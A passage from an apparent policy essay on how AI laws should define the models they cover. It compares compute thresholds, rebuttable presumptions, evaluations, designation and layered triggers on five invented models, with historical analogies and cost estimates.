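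The other difficulty is that officials learn little about protein models from overseeing frontier companies, so a principle for biological tools would never become a rule unless someone deliberately collected the evidence.

### When a proxy stops working

Rules can also get worse over time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, studies laws that use a measurable proxy for what the lawmaker cares about. It defines misspecification as occurring when the proxy no longer serves the law's purpose, either because of careless drafting or because the technology changed.

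Its example closest to AI is US controls on supercomputer exports. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so officials raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. That was about 436 times the 1991 limit, equivalent to roughly doubling it every year.

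In the late 1990s, people learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. This became a bigger problem than the choice of number, because anyone could exceed any limit by buying enough machines below it. The government still kept using the measure until 2006. AI may develop in a similar way. Companies already run many small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a system of hundreds of them is safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

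The article's remedies include stating a law's purpose in its text, reviewing the law regularly and updating it fast. A statement of purpose can help a court interpret a vague term such as "foundation model", but it is unlikely to help with a clear definition that turns out to be wrong. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home recording that applied to digital tape recorders but excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court recognised that its reading would "effectively eviscerate" the law, but followed the text anyway. If a law set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a court would probably do the same and decline to apply it to a model trained with 10²³, whatever the law's stated purpose.

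### Keeping the trigger up to date

An automatic adjustment changes the threshold without a new decision. For example, a law could lower it at the rate at which algorithms are thought to improve. If the threshold began at 10²⁶ and halved every nine months, it would be

10²⁶ × ½^(24/9) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

after two years. But if the compute needed for a given ability really halved every three months, a developer could by then match the original 10²⁶ model with about 4 × 10²³ operations, a fortieth of the new threshold. If progress were slower than the formula assumed, the law would cover more and more harmless models.

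Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the frontier, for example at 1 per cent of the compute used in the largest known training run. Like a capability cut-off set relative to the best models, this would keep the number of covered models small but exempt models whose dangerous abilities were no longer new. A single formula can't raise the threshold as the frontier advances and also lower it as a given dangerous ability takes less compute to reach, so a law that aims to do both needs two thresholds.

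*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests a different kind of automatic adjustment, in which the law would cover models whose abilities are unfamiliar. Similarly, under American chemical law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies already make in the United States, and anything not on the list counts as new and needs permission. A similar AI law would stop covering a type of model once regulators understood it. It could cover a very small model, such as the first one to design a new class of virus. But an official would have to decide what counts as unfamiliar, or the law would need another proxy for unfamiliarity.

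An expiry date prompts lawmakers or officials to review a trigger, but the statute must specify what happens if they don't. If the threshold lapses, the law covers nothing. Senate Bill 1047 would have had a California agency set new compute figures for 2027, with the old ones staying in force until it did. This is safer than letting the threshold lapse, but it puts little pressure on the agency to act. A law could instead cut the threshold tenfold if nobody had reviewed it by a certain date, which would give large companies a strong reason to demand a review.

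Expiry dates are better suited to designations of individual models. If each designation ended after a year unless officials renewed it and gave reasons, the developer of a harmless model wouldn't have to start a case to get off the list.

American states have chosen scheduled review. Besides California's yearly recommendations, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must report every year from January 2028, including any changes it recommends to the law, according to the New York State Senate. In both states the threshold is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, although many experts still recommend well-run ones.

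A review also needs evidence about the models that the law leaves out. Reviewers would do better to test models with worrying training data or reported incidents than a random sample, because hazardous models are probably too rare for random sampling to find. If 10 of 10,000 small models were hazardous, a random sample of 200 would have only an 18 per cent chance of including any of them, and testing all 200 would cost $100 million at $0.5 million each.

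### Five models and five triggers

The combinations are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose a regulator faces five invented models, and the law's purpose is to cover all but the last:

- a general model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations
- an efficient frontier model trained with 4 × 10²⁵
- a chatbot with dangerous skills, distilled from the largest model by another company with 10²⁴
- a hazardous biological model trained with 2 × 10²³
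- a harmless general model trained with 2 × 10²⁵

Under the layered design in this comparison, any general model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be covered, but its developer can rebut the presumption. Any model distilled from a covered one must be tested, regardless of its cost, and any biological model trained on listed pathogen data must undergo an expert assessment. Officials can also designate any other model. If designation is the only trigger, officials examine the three largest models in the comparison but don't learn about the other two.

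The table counts only tests and assessments that help decide whether the law covers a model. It assumes that tests of general models are accurate and that only the developer of the harmless model tries to rebut a presumption.

| Trigger | Misses | False alarms | Tests | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ threshold | 3 (efficient, distilled, biological) | 0 | 0 | Before training |
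| 10²⁵ presumption with rebuttal | 2 (distilled, biological) | 1 until rebuttal succeeds, then 0 | 1 | Before training; a rebuttal may take until after it |
| Evaluation of every model | 0, or 1 if the biological test fails | 0 | 5 | After training |
| Designation alone | 2 (distilled, biological) | 0 | 3 | When officials decide, usually after training |
| Layered design | 0, or up to 2 if the chatbot's developer hides its source and experts misjudge the biological model | 1 until rebuttal succeeds, then 0 | 3 | Before training, whether duties or a test will apply; after training, the result of the test |

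Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ catches the efficient frontier model but requires one rebuttal. Only the layered design and evaluation of every model catch the distilled and biological models. If missing one of these models could cost billions, a few extra tests are worth paying for.

But the layered design does well partly because whoever chose its layers already knew the five models. A sixth model might be a small chatbot, trained from scratch, that is very good at hacking. It would have no covered parent and no pathogen data, so the layered design would catch it only if officials heard about it and designated it. Testing every model would catch it directly.

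The number of tests also matters much more with thousands of models than with the five in the table. Giving the full test to 10,000 small models would cost $5 billion. Suppose 400 of them used listed pathogen data and another 5,000 were distilled from covered models, which is plausible because distillation is so cheap. Testing the 400 would cost $200 million, but testing the 5,000 would cost $2.5 billion, so the distilled models would need a cheap first screen. If screening cost $5,000 a model and 5 per cent went on to the full test, the screening and full tests for this group would cost about $150 million, bringing the total for both groups to $350 million.

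That is slightly more than the $304 million it would cost to screen all ten thousand models and fully test those flagged. But the layered design doesn't rely on a cheap screen for protein models, which nobody has yet, and it would leave 4,600 developers alone.

### Is a layered trigger too complicated?

Every layer needs definitions, and even compute is harder to define than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the same work twice if a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also ask whether a law should cover a small model if a covered model invented its design. States might answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

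The European Commission has answered several such questions. Developers must count the compute used to generate private training data, even data they later threw away, but not the compute used in failed experiments that contributed nothing to the model. The Commission also allows estimates to be wrong by up to 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A layered law would need similar answers about distillation and pathogen data.

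Most developers would never need to read those answers. Before training, they could ask whether their model will use more than 10²⁵ operations, whether they will train it on another model's outputs, and whether their data includes listed pathogens. A developer who answers no to all three can stop there, unless officials later designate the model. The complexity mainly affects developers close to one of these lines, who have the most reason to study the details.

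Combining triggers also gives companies more to argue about in court. If a law covers only models that meet every test, a developer has to defeat just one test to escape it, but if meeting any test is enough, the developer has to defeat every one that applies to its model. Under the second kind of law, a large laboratory's distilled chatbot might meet two tests, so winning an argument about compute wouldn't exempt it. A small biological model would probably meet only one, so its coverage would depend on whether that test survived a challenge. Legislatures can limit the effect of a successful challenge by providing that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one part, as New York's original act did.

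Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that companies will arrange their training to stay outside a definition, and that regulators will respond with audits that cost everyone money without making anyone safer. This objection is strongest against the distillation layer, because distillation is hard for outsiders to detect. The law would depend on developers telling the truth, with penalties for those caught lying, so honest developers would pay for tests that dishonest ones avoided.

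Testing costs are a particular problem for universities, which make most of the publicly documented biological models. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. The same exemption in a layered law would exclude the biological model if an exempt university had made it, even if the model met the rest of the trigger. A state could protect academic research without creating this gap by keeping universities under the testing requirement and paying for the tests itself.
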